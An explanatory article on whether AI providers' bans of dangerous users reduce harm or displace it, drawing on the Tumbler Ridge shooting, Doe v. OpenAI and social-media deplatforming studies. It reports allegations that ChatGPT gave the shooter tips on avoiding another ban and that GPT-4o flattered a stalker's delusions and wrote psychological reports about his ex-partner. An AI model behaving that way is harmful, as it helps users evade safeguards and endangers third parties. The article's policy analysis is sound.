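# Does banning dangerous users from AI services reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

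## What an account ban does and what displaced harm would mean

The provider of an AI service, such as a chatbot or an image generator, can close a user's account permanently (a ban) or temporarily (a pause). Providers ban people for many reasons, including password sharing. The bans that matter for public safety are bans on dangerous users, meaning people whose conduct on the service suggests serious harm to others, whether or not the suspicion is right. They may seem to be planning a shooting, stalking an ex-partner, running a fraud or looking for sexual images of children.

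A ban stops a person from using that account, but what happens afterwards is disputed. Some people give up. Others open a new account, switch to a model that nobody monitors, or carry on without AI, in which case the ban may only have moved the harm elsewhere.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In the best-known example, OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, banned a user eight months before she carried out a school shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a member of staff, injured about two dozen other people and shot herself.

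OpenAI acknowledged much of what happened in between in a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not call the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary added that OpenAI would report the first account today under its revised criteria. In April, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

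Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints in September. They accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, they claim that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the central part of this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had debated calling the police, but who made the final decision, and on what grounds, remains contested.

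Lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, allege that the ban was a one-off deactivation that was easy to get around, and that OpenAI itself explained how. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, they cite customer-service instructions for registering again "immediately" with another email address. The magazine says these instructions appear in a help article on deactivated accounts.

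OpenAI has published advice about opening a new account with a different email address in *Can you reactivate my deleted account?*, but that page is for people who deleted their own accounts and do not want to wait 30 days to reuse the same address. On OpenAI's community forum, in a thread titled *OpenAI deactivated my account after I added $5,780 in credits*, a locked-out customer quoted an automated message containing the same advice. A later version of the help page, *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*, separates deleted accounts from deactivated ones and directs people with deactivated accounts elsewhere. It is therefore quite plausible that some banned users received advice meant for people who had deleted their accounts. It is for the court to determine whether Van Rootselaar did, though hardly anyone would need a help page to open a second account with a second email address.

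No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. In September the company filed dozens of motions asking the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province does not want the cases moved there. Its premier blamed the September suits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026), and on 21 September its attorney general announced that the province had also sued in California (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the shooter's chat logs entirely sealed (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

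In another motion to dismiss, this one on the substance of the case, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. A psychotherapist has such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI denies that it is in the same position. The company filed the motion some weeks ago, but the unredacted text came out only on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

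The motion also makes claims about what the shooter did after she regained access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post summarising a TechCrunch story, reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she see a professional. OpenAI also says that after the autumn 2025 updates and a series of replies that withheld the dangerous parts of what she asked for, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. She must have been on her second account by then, since the ban dates from June.

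This is a litigant's account at third hand, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI's products behaved much worse. According to a Mother Jones investigation summarised in MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban. Her stated intention to switch also doesn't prove that she switched. But if OpenAI's version is roughly right, within eight months she lost her account, came back, left of her own accord and killed eight people.

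### From an automated flag to an appeal

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a procedure in which automated review comes before human review. Other providers' procedures will differ in detail, but any large service with hundreds of millions of users would probably need to follow the same basic order.

The software includes classifiers, programs trained to sort text or images into categories such as threats of violence. It also includes reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal. When one of these tools flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the flagged passage, along with the surrounding conversation, and looks for any pattern over time. The reviewer needs this context because a novelist and someone planning a killing can type the same sentence.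 The reviewer can then dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer examination, or conclude that the user has broken the rules.

If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones, though that detection failed in the Tumbler Ridge case. Most cases end there. OpenAI investigates a small number further and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Passing a case to police, family, a support service or a threatened person is called a referral, and it is a separate decision from the ban. The reviewers of June 2025 chose a ban but decided against a referral.

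Deactivation figures are a poor guide to the number of dangerous users, because accounts close for many other reasons. OpenAI's help article on deactivation lists violence and child exploitation, but also misuse of access keys, failure to complete an identity check and suspected break-ins by a third party. For some violations, OpenAI warns the user first and closes the account only if the user ignores the warning.

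Finally, a banned user can appeal through a link in the notification email or through a web form, and OpenAI sometimes reverses the ban. Doe (2026), a woman suing the company under a pseudonym, describes one such reversal in a court declaration. In August 2025 OpenAI deactivated the account of a man she knew, for activity labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". It upheld the ban, then lifted it a day later. She says the man had also used ChatGPT to write psychological reports about her, which he sent to her friends and colleagues. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, she was his ex-girlfriend, and her complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to send her death threats. A San Francisco judge eventually ordered the account to stay blocked.

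These are allegations, and one reversal does not show that appeals go wrong often. Users need some way to appeal because flags are sometimes mistaken. But the appeal, as OpenAI describes it, involves only the company and the user, which leaves out the person with the most to lose from a wrong decision.

A ban also has limits that no procedure can fix. It cannot take back what the model has already told the user. The provider can also no longer see what that user does, so any later warning sign will appear on an account the provider does not recognise, on another company's service, or nowhere. That loss is the main argument for monitoring, which means leaving a suspect's account open and reviewing it closely.

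### Different users have different substitutes

What a banned person does next depends on what they wanted the AI for.

Besides Tumbler Ridge, Mother Jones lists other attacks by lone perpetrators who allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare, including a bombing in Las Vegas, a stabbing at a Finnish school and a shooting at Florida State University. Specialists in threat assessment told the magazine that chatbots make it far easier than ordinary internet use does to move from violent thoughts towards action, because they offer tactical advice along with steady encouragement. If they are right, a ban significantly hinders an attacker who falls back on a search engine but does little to hinder one who finds another agreeable chatbot.

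An account ban doesn't remove a stalker's fixation on a particular person. Mother Jones mentions a Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women and who, according to court documents, relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" to justify his thinking. The AI supplies such stalkers with validation, and in Doe's case it also supplied official-looking documents. A banned stalker can still get validation from another chatbot and write the threats himself.

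Fraud and hacking crews are more like businesses, and a ban adds to their costs. A crew can keep spare accounts or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the developer can't ban people who use a copy. It will give up a scheme when the scheme stops making money, so bans could plausibly end barely profitable schemes but not lucrative ones.

A state influence team is different again, since its members are paid and have superiors who expect results. They are very unlikely to stop because a provider closed their accounts. Governments ran propaganda operations with human writers long before chatbots existed and can do so again, so the most a ban can realistically do is delay the operation, make it more expensive and perhaps expose it publicly.

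A user who seeks child abuse images wants the images themselves. After a ban, he could turn to an open-weight image model on his own computer, a fringe service that attracts users by applying few rules, or photographs and videos of real children. If he turns to material showing real children, the harm could be different in kind from what the provider saw, and worse.

This reasoning is based on motive, and real cases can fit more than one category. The man in Doe's case came to OpenAI's attention over weapons of mass killing, but his former girlfriend says he was tormenting her.

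### Displacement and its opposite

In criminology, displacement means that harm prevented in one place reappears in another place, by another method or at another time. Police who clear drug dealers from a street corner want to know whether the dealers have stopped selling or moved two streets away. Similarly, an AI provider that bans a dangerous user wants to know whether that person has stopped trying to cause harm or is continuing elsewhere.

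Displacement by place, or migration, means that the banned user moves to a different AI service or model and asks it for the same things. Displacement by method means that the user drops AI and gets help from a search engine, a forum or an accomplice, or chooses a cruder plan that needs no help. Displacement by time means that the user waits. Re-registration, where a banned user returns to the same service through a new account, is mostly displacement by time, because the service and the method stay the same. One person can go through several of these, as Van Rootselaar may have done.

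The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, where a measure also reduces harm in places it wasn't applied. A provider that bans a fraud crew might share its findings with competitors, who then close the crew's accounts on their own services. A ban might disrupt a group enough that it breaks up. Other users might hear about the ban and drop their own plans, including users the provider had never noticed. A count of what banned people do next would not include this effect on other users.

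Displacement is also a matter of degree. If a ban prevents ten frauds on one service and the crew commits four elsewhere instead, there are still six fewer frauds overall. A ban has no net benefit if the displaced harm equals the harm prevented, and it backfires if the displaced harm is larger.

### The net effect

A ban should be judged by its net effect, which is the change in total expected harm everywhere, not only on the service that issued it. In the simplest model, a banned user takes one of three routes: stopping AI use, returning to the same service, or migrating to another. The expected harm after a ban is the probability of each route times the harm expected from a user who takes it, added up across the three. The net effect is that total minus the harm expected if the provider had left the account alone.

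The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the sum behaves. Harm without a ban is set at 100.

| After the ban, the user... | Case A: probability × harm | Case B: probability × harm |
|---|---|---|
| stops using AI | 50% × 60 = 30 | 20% × 60 = 12 |
| returns to the service | 20% × 90 = 18 | 30% × 90 = 27 |
| migrates | 30% × 80 = 24 | 50% × 130 = 65 |
| **Total** | **72** | **104** |

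In case A, the ban reduces harm by 28%, even though half the users keep using AI somewhere. In case B, it increases harm slightly.

Two things changed between the cases, and the result flips only when both change. If half the users migrate, as in case B, but do only 80 units of harm each, the total is 79 and the ban still helps. If migrants do 130 units each but only 30% of users migrate, as in case A, the total is 87. So evidence that many banned users move elsewhere does not show that bans fail. The total is a weighted average of the three harm figures, so it cannot exceed 100 unless at least one of them does. Anyone who believes bans backfire therefore has to explain why people on some route become more dangerous than they would have been with their accounts open. With case B's probabilities, the ban increases total harm only if harm per migrant exceeds 122 units.

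A ban could increase harm if the user moves to a service that answers questions the old one refused, or one that has no reviewers and never calls the police. The ban itself might also feed a grievance. But the new model might be less capable, and switching services takes time, during which some people cool off or get caught. Whether a ban increases or reduces harm on balance is an empirical question.

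Banned users who migrate are probably the more determined ones, and they might have done more harm than average with their old accounts too. So a researcher who found that migrants do 130 units of harm, against an average of 100 for users who were not banned, could not conclude that migration made them more harmful.

The harm in the top row is 60 rather than zero because many dangerous users find AI helpful but don't need it. A stalker who never opens a chatbot again still has his fixation, and a would-be attacker may still have a weapon and a date in mind. According to OpenAI's figures, Van Rootselaar had almost stopped using ChatGPT before she attacked the school. A provider watching only for a drop in use would have taken that drop as a good sign.

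The baseline of 100 also depends on what the provider would have done with the open account. The expected harm might be well under 100 if the provider would have monitored the account closely or added friction (warnings, limits, pauses and other measures short of a ban that make misuse slower or harder) rather than ignored it. A ban that scores 72 could then be the worse choice. A referral can accompany a ban and might lower the harm on all three routes at once, which is roughly what the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs think would have happened if OpenAI had called the police in June 2025.

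## Three views on whether banning dangerous users works

People who argue about bans seldom quantify the three routes. They argue from cases and general claims about how people behave, and most reach one of three conclusions: bans reduce harm, bans move harm elsewhere or make it worse, or a ban with no further action fails to act on a warning.

### Bans withdraw help

Supporters of bans argue that AI gives dangerous users something they would struggle to get elsewhere, and that a ban takes it away. Some banned users will look for a replacement, but that takes time and effort, and some will give up or get caught in the meantime. Other users will behave better to keep their accounts. If all this is true, and the ban doesn't make the remaining users much more dangerous, total harm falls.

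OpenAI's stated policy fits this view. The company aims to revoke access immediately when it finds a "bannable offense", and it says bans for violence make clear to users that they have crossed a line. That might deter the banned user, but it's less clear how it would deter anyone else, since OpenAI also says that most enforcement stays between the company and the user, so other people don't hear about it. The exception is the company's public reports on the influence operations and other organised misuse it has disrupted. Professional groups may well read those reports, though a teenager acting alone probably doesn't.

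OpenAI's policy says it wants to minimise the use of its own services for violence. It could achieve that completely even if every banned user carried on with a competitor's service. The best-documented argument that bans protect people comes from a woman who went to court to get a user banned.

### Doe v. OpenAI

A woman using the pseudonym Jane Doe sued OpenAI on 9 April 2026. Her ex-boyfriend had lost his ChatGPT account and regained it a day later. According to the *Complaint* (2026), drafted by her law firm, Edelson PC, he is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, he believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a professional in July 2025, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

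He had ChatGPT write dozens of psychological reports about her, and he sent them to people she knew. In one, his "Final Integrity Score" was 96% and hers was 26%.

OpenAI banned him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" on 28 August, rejected his appeal the same day and told him it would not consider another. The next day it apologised and restored his access. He then wrote to the safety team to demand compensation and the return of his paid subscription, and included a link to one of the reports, with Doe's full name in it. OpenAI replied that he should check he had logged into the right account. He answered that this was "a matter of life or death" and begged the company to call him.

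On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. Support staff answered that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She heard nothing further, and he kept his account.

In late December he left her a voicemail wondering whether someone had put her "6 feet under", and another warning that she might not walk away "with your legs intact". In January he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Less than two weeks later police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. But the state took too long to move him there from jail, and on 8 April the court dismissed the charges and ordered his release, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application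 for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day, and the company suspended the man's accounts within about a day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the suspension in place until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. Bloomberg Government reported that Kahn also gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers.

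The lawyers wrote the complaint without those logs, working from what the man had sent to Doe, and some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They say that when an OpenAI employee restored the account in August, it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but the screenshot showing this title dates from about 25 September. Another title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", sounds like a plan for violence. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. He is probably right, because a list of files the man had emailed to OpenAI included a paper on that theory. The weapons flag could have come from a similar misreading, though the public record doesn't show whether it did. The voicemails and texts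 are threatening regardless of what the chat titles meant.

The case supports bans because ChatGPT added to the harassment. Doe told OpenAI that her ex-boyfriend could produce far more material with it than alone, and that official-looking documents made him more certain of his beliefs. Her lawyers argue that, by comparison, closing one account would not burden OpenAI at all.

He might also have struggled to replace what he lost. He wrote in an email to Doe that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" and began agreeing with him only after "thousands of hours" of input. GPT-4o could remember details from earlier conversations. Another chatbot would have started without that history and might have disagreed with him for quite a while.

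But a ban in November could have stopped the reports without stopping the threats, because he didn't need AI to leave a voicemail. The judge's order cut him off from ChatGPT, but OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o, the model whose responses had described him as sane.

### The duty not to assist

Some people support bans regardless of their effects. On this view, it is wrong to knowingly help someone hurt a third person, and a provider does so if it keeps serving a user it knows is planning harm. It should therefore stop, even if the user will find another helper within the hour. Similarly, a shopkeeper can refuse to sell an axe to a man raging about his wife without checking whether the shop next door has one.

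OpenAI's "zero-tolerance policy" on the use of its tools to assist violence seems more like this kind of principle than a prediction about total harm. Doe's first legal claim, negligent entrustment, rests on the same principle. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend can be liable for the crash, and Edelson PC argues that OpenAI similarly supplied a product to a man it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously.

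The legal version depends partly on results. Doe has to show that the man's access to ChatGPT was a substantial factor in her injuries, and OpenAI could presumably reply that he would have harassed her anyway. The moral version doesn't depend on whether he would have, so evidence that banned users move to other services can't refute it.

However, the duty forbids only helping, and a model can refuse a request while the account stays open. A provider that trusted its model to refuse reliably could argue that it had met the duty without banning anyone. Few people would rely on refusals alone, given Doe's account that GPT-4o wrote the reports when it should have declined.

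Even if banning a user reduces harm, a court shouldn't necessarily order it. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that OpenAI can choose to cut off a user without raising a free-speech problem, but that a judge's order to do so raises a serious one when the user is not a party to the case and cannot be heard. At the hearing, OpenAI's lawyers cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. They argued that an order blocking a man from using ChatGPT for any purpose, including looking things up, would be far too broad. These objections concern who may ban a person and how completely, and a ban that violated his rights could still reduce harm.

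### Bans move the harm

The computer scientist Jeremy Blackburn helped study people who joined Gab, a platform with few rules, after Twitter or Reddit suspended them. In a 2021 Binghamton University press release, *Study shows users banned from social platforms go elsewhere with increased toxicity*, he warned platforms against banning people and then declaring success, because those people "don't disappear".

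Blackburn accepts that a ban improves the platform that issues it, but his argument is about what happens elsewhere. Banned users can move to other platforms, which tend to be more permissive. The followers who go with them are probably the most committed, and these are the people a platform should worry about most. A ban can therefore leave a smaller audience that sees more extreme material, which he doesn't think is obviously an improvement. So improvement on the platform that issued the ban is poor evidence that harm has fallen overall.

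Some of this applies to AI better than the rest. A social media ban takes away a person's audience, which is often what they wanted most. A chatbot user has no audience to lose, so moving elsewhere is easier. But a fringe platform is dangerous partly because of the other people on it, and someone using a model alone on their own computer doesn't meet them. Whether that user becomes more extreme depends on the model's output.

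OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the groups it investigates seldom limit themselves to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A group that already uses several models doesn't need to look for a substitute when one service bans it. Threat-assessment experts told *Mother Jones* that violent individuals often get past technology companies' restrictions and keep refining their plans.

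Neither source claims that bans increase harm. The argument for that stronger claim has two more premises: that nobody will be watching the user wherever he goes next, and that exclusion worsens the grievance that made him dangerous.

The case of Doe's ex-boyfriend shows how a ban might feed a grievance. Two days after getting his account back, he was still complaining in emails that OpenAI had "accused" him of mass casualty weapons activity and blocked him. He already believed that an industry was out to get him, and he could easily have taken a permanent ban as further proof. Edelson PC uses the same emails to argue that the reinstatement emboldened him instead, by convincing him he had been right all along. Both effects could be real. If so, banning him and then apologising may have been worse than either keeping the ban or never imposing it.

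He also seems to have thought any chatbot would do, at least for simple jobs. On New Year's Eve he sent Doe and her family a threat in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and told them to paste it into "any AI" to read it. According to her complaint, he used ChatGPT to encode it, but many free websites can do the same.

A ban also gives up any good influence the chatbot might have. *Declaration of Jane Doe* (Doe, 2026) includes a July 2025 email in which Doe tried to use that influence. She knew the user would listen to ChatGPT but not to her, so she wrote a prompt asking for an honest assessment of the mental state behind one of his messages and asked him to paste it in. He replied that he had used a modified version, and he remained convinced that he was well. A less agreeable model might have given him an answer he needed to hear, but only if he had an account.

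Blackburn says in the same press release that the right answer for platforms is probably somewhere between "unfettered access and banning everybody".

### A ban alone wastes a warning

In his main investigation of chatbots and mass shootings (Mother Jones, 2026), Mark Follman writes that after the warning signs in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI "banned the account for misuse and moved on". People who share his concern may accept the ban but object that OpenAI then moved on.

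They argue that a person on the way to violence may tell a chatbot things that family, teachers and police never hear. The provider can close the account, but it can't visit the person, treat them, take away a gun or get a potential victim out of the house. Other people can, if somebody tells them in time. A provider that bans the user and tells nobody therefore wastes the most useful thing it had, which was its information about the person.

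Follman's sources work in behavioural threat assessment, in which mental health professionals and police try to judge whether someone is moving towards violence and to step in early. Interventions stopped all the high-risk chatbot users they described to Mother Jones (2026) before the users hurt anyone.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The sources are unnamed, and the published accounts omit how many cases there were and whether any of the warnings came from an AI company. No one can know how many of those people would have attacked if left alone.

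Doe's lawyers make the same argument on behalf of a potential victim. They asked the court to order OpenAI to ban the man, ensure he had no new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to get back in, warn the police and anyone else he appeared to be threatening, and hand over his chat logs. Edelson PC pointed out that OpenAI had already tried a suspension alone and reversed it. The request to be told about attempts to return is clever because it would make the ban a way to detect continued risk. Four attempts by a stalker in one week would be a useful warning, provided that someone passed it on.

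It is harder to agree on what the further action should be. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, the Canadian policy researchers Owen and Hayes open their case for regulation with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, noting that OpenAI banned the shooter without contacting the police. But they warn against making compulsory reporting the priority. They say a "reporting-first approach" raises privacy and constitutional problems and neglects how companies design their products. They want providers to assess risks, publish plans for reducing them and answer to an independent regulator. In their view, the main failure was that an American company made the decision alone and no Canadian authority could examine it.

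Providers also have legal reasons to be wary. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. 정 (2026), a Korean lawyer, writes in the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that a company that reviews conversations for danger may end up with more liability than one that never looks. People can accuse it of negligence if it stays silent about what it finds, or of violating a user's privacy if it reports him. 정 advises companies to settle in advance who decides and by what criteria, and to keep records that nobody can alter.

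If courts did punish companies for noticing, some would presumably look less hard, and there would be fewer warnings to waste.

### Agreement on one case, disagreement on another

James Gates, of North Carolina, is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan his murder in detail. The company says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. If his unproven allegations are true, nearly everyone should approve of that response. The ban withdraws ChatGPT's help, and because the police know about his wife, she wouldn't escape everyone's notice by moving to another chatbot. Gates also knows about the danger.

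The three views no longer agree when the user is part of a well-resourced operation. OpenAI also banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose activity revealed a covert influence operation. A defender of bans would say that this made the operation slower and more expensive. Someone who worries about displacement would reply that such operators already use several models, and that the ban left OpenAI less able to see their plans. Referral in the usual sense is not much use here, because there is no single victim to warn and little point in reporting someone associated with law enforcement to the police. The nearest equivalent is to publish the findings so that other companies can look for the same people, and OpenAI did publish a report.

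People who agree on the facts of the Tumbler Ridge case can still draw different lessons from it. The shooter got around her ban with a second account. A defender of bans would say OpenAI should have enforced the ban better, while a displacement sceptic would say this is what banned users usually do. A threat-assessment specialist would worry less about the second account than about nobody calling the police after the first was banned.

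### The questions that divide them

Leaving aside the duty not to assist, which stands or falls on moral grounds, the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

1. Do banned users return to the same service? If most of them come back unnoticed, a ban withdraws help for an afternoon. If the provider catches most of them, or if many never try, the case for bans is much stronger.

2. Do they migrate, and to what? A stalker who ends up with a mainstream chatbot that refuses to profile his ex-girlfriend is worse off than before, and she is safer. A stalker who finds a service with no rules may have gained from the ban.

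3. What is lost when the provider stops seeing them? This depends on what the provider would have done with the information. After August 2025 OpenAI could see the account of Doe's ex-boyfriend for months, and it received alarming emails from him and a plea for help from her. By her account it did nothing. An open account is only worth watching if somebody acts on what they see.

4. Do lesser measures do better? Doe's suit contains one candidate. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. If it worked, that rule would have blocked the reports about her without closing anyone's account, and her ex-boyfriend could not have escaped it by registering again with a new email address. He could still have taken the job to another company's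 chatbot.

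## What happened when social media platforms banned users

Social media platforms were banning people in large numbers years before AI providers were, a practice researchers call deplatforming, and studies have followed some of the people removed. A platform can close one person's account or a whole forum, and a hosting company can take an entire site offline. Most of the research deals with hate speech, conspiracy theories and false claims about elections. The studies below show who left, where some of them went and how they behaved there. None measured violence, fraud or stalking, so they can't settle whether bans prevent those.

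### On the platform that issued the ban

Reddit consists of thousands of user-run forums called subreddits. In 2015 it closed two hateful ones, r/FatPeopleHate and r/CoonTown. A 2017 study by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues, perhaps the first major study of a ban like this, examined the members' posts. According to *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023), the study found that members either left Reddit or used much less hate speech, and that other subreddits didn't become noticeably more hateful. But the study covers only Reddit, and some who left went to Voat, a similar site with fewer rules.

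Reddit had closed the forums but left the members' accounts open. It did the same on a much larger scale in June 2020, when it closed about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular ones from seven months before the closures to seven months after. A program scored each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how insulting, hateful or threatening it was. After the closures, 15.6% of the members stopped posting on Reddit, and the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average.

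That version of the study had no comparison group, so the fall in toxicity might have happened because Reddit as a whole was getting politer. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison group of about 17,000 users of large subreddits that stayed open. Only about 2% of those users stopped posting, so the closures seem to have driven people away. But with the comparison group and a slightly different way of averaging, the estimated fall in toxicity shrank to 4.1%, or 0.006 on the scale.

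The people who left Reddit had been more toxic than those who stayed. Their departure was good for Reddit, but the study doesn't show where they went. It also tracked accounts, so it would have counted a member who returned under a new name as gone.

About 5% of the people who stayed became much more toxic, with scores rising by more than 0.1 when the average was about 0.14. Some of this is surely noise, because individual scores fluctuate anyway. The spread of scores also widened in the comparison group, but it widened about three times as much among members of the closed forums, so the ban probably made some people angrier. Most of the users who became much more toxic didn't post more or get more responses than before, which limited the damage on Reddit.

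Jhaver and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter's (now X's) bans of three influencers, Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. People tweeted about them much less afterwards, and their supporters' tweets became less toxic overall, although Cima and colleagues note that some supporters became far more active and toxic. The study covered only three people on one platform, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied what happened after Facebook removed members of six hate organisations. The organisations' audiences read and posted less hateful material on average, but the people closest to the organisations reacted against the removals at first.

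The largest test on Twitter came after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when the company removed about 70,000 accounts. McCabe and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 500,000 users who were active around the election. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the sharing of links to misinformation dropped sharply, partly because the banned accounts had stopped posting and partly because their followers had less to pass on. Some users who regularly spread misinformation also left without being banned, including followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. The researchers couldn't say how much of the drop the bans had caused, because the riot, the bans and the news coverage came within a few days of each other.

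Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, studied more ordinary users, recruited through a survey during the 2020 election. They tracked the political slant of the news that about 760 of these users shared, and matched each user with a Reddit user who had shared similar news. Just after the bans, the news the Twitter users shared became more extreme, by about the difference in slant between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost. Within a few weeks it had moved back, and it kept moving towards the centre. The Reddit users didn't follow this pattern.

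The study also found little sign of migration, with 16 accounts posting links to the fringe sites Gab, BitChute or Parler before the bans and 23 afterwards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who had left Twitter for Gab wouldn't be posting links on Twitter. Conservative respondents were also the most likely to have stopped posting by the end of the study.

There is one documented case of bans having a benefit elsewhere on Reddit, though it was small. The subreddit r/exredpill is for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a group of online communities hostile to women. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) estimates that after Reddit banned two manosphere forums, r/Braincels and r/MGTOW, 67 more of their users posted in r/exredpill than otherwise would have, 46 from the first and 21 from the second.

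### People who moved

In a study of Gab, Ali and colleagues (2021) searched 29 million posts for people whose Twitter or Reddit accounts had been suspended. Binghamton University reports that 59% of the Twitter users they identified (1,152 of 1,961) and 76% of the Reddit users (3,958 of 5,216) opened Gab accounts after their last post on the old platform.

The study's percentages may not show that most banned users migrate, though other researchers have read them that way. The team seems to have started with people on Gab and worked backwards. If so, the sample could not have included anyone who was banned and then gave up social media, and the percentages only separate people who joined Gab after the ban from people who already had an account there. The finding that people became more active and more toxic after moving doesn't have this problem, though it applies only to those who moved.

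Some banned communities built their own websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two from Reddit, r/The_Donald and r/incels (a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a sex life). Both communities were much less active on their new sites and attracted fewer newcomers, but some of the remaining users became more toxic and more radical.

Voat offers a more direct comparison because many people kept their Reddit usernames when they moved there. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared the old and new versions of two communities in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. The share of toxic comments rose from 29% to 36% in FatPeopleHate and from 21% to 30% in GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum. Users were somewhat less active than on Reddit. These figures exclude people who moved under a new name. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation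 decisions that includes the Voat migrations, covers only users with matching names.

The destination probably also matters. FatPeopleHate users arrived when Voat was nearly empty, while QAnon users found several QAnon communities already there. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) suggests that the state of the receiving site may shape the result as much as the people who arrive. It also examines what happened to users who were already on Voat to talk about games or technology when the newcomers arrived. Researchers have weaker evidence of migration when they can't match usernames across sites. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) measures talk about migration on Voat, which can't show that any particular person moved.

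The evidence from Gettr, a Twitter lookalike launched in July 2021, is less alarming. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had suspended with 1,588 who still had working Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the suspended users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others.

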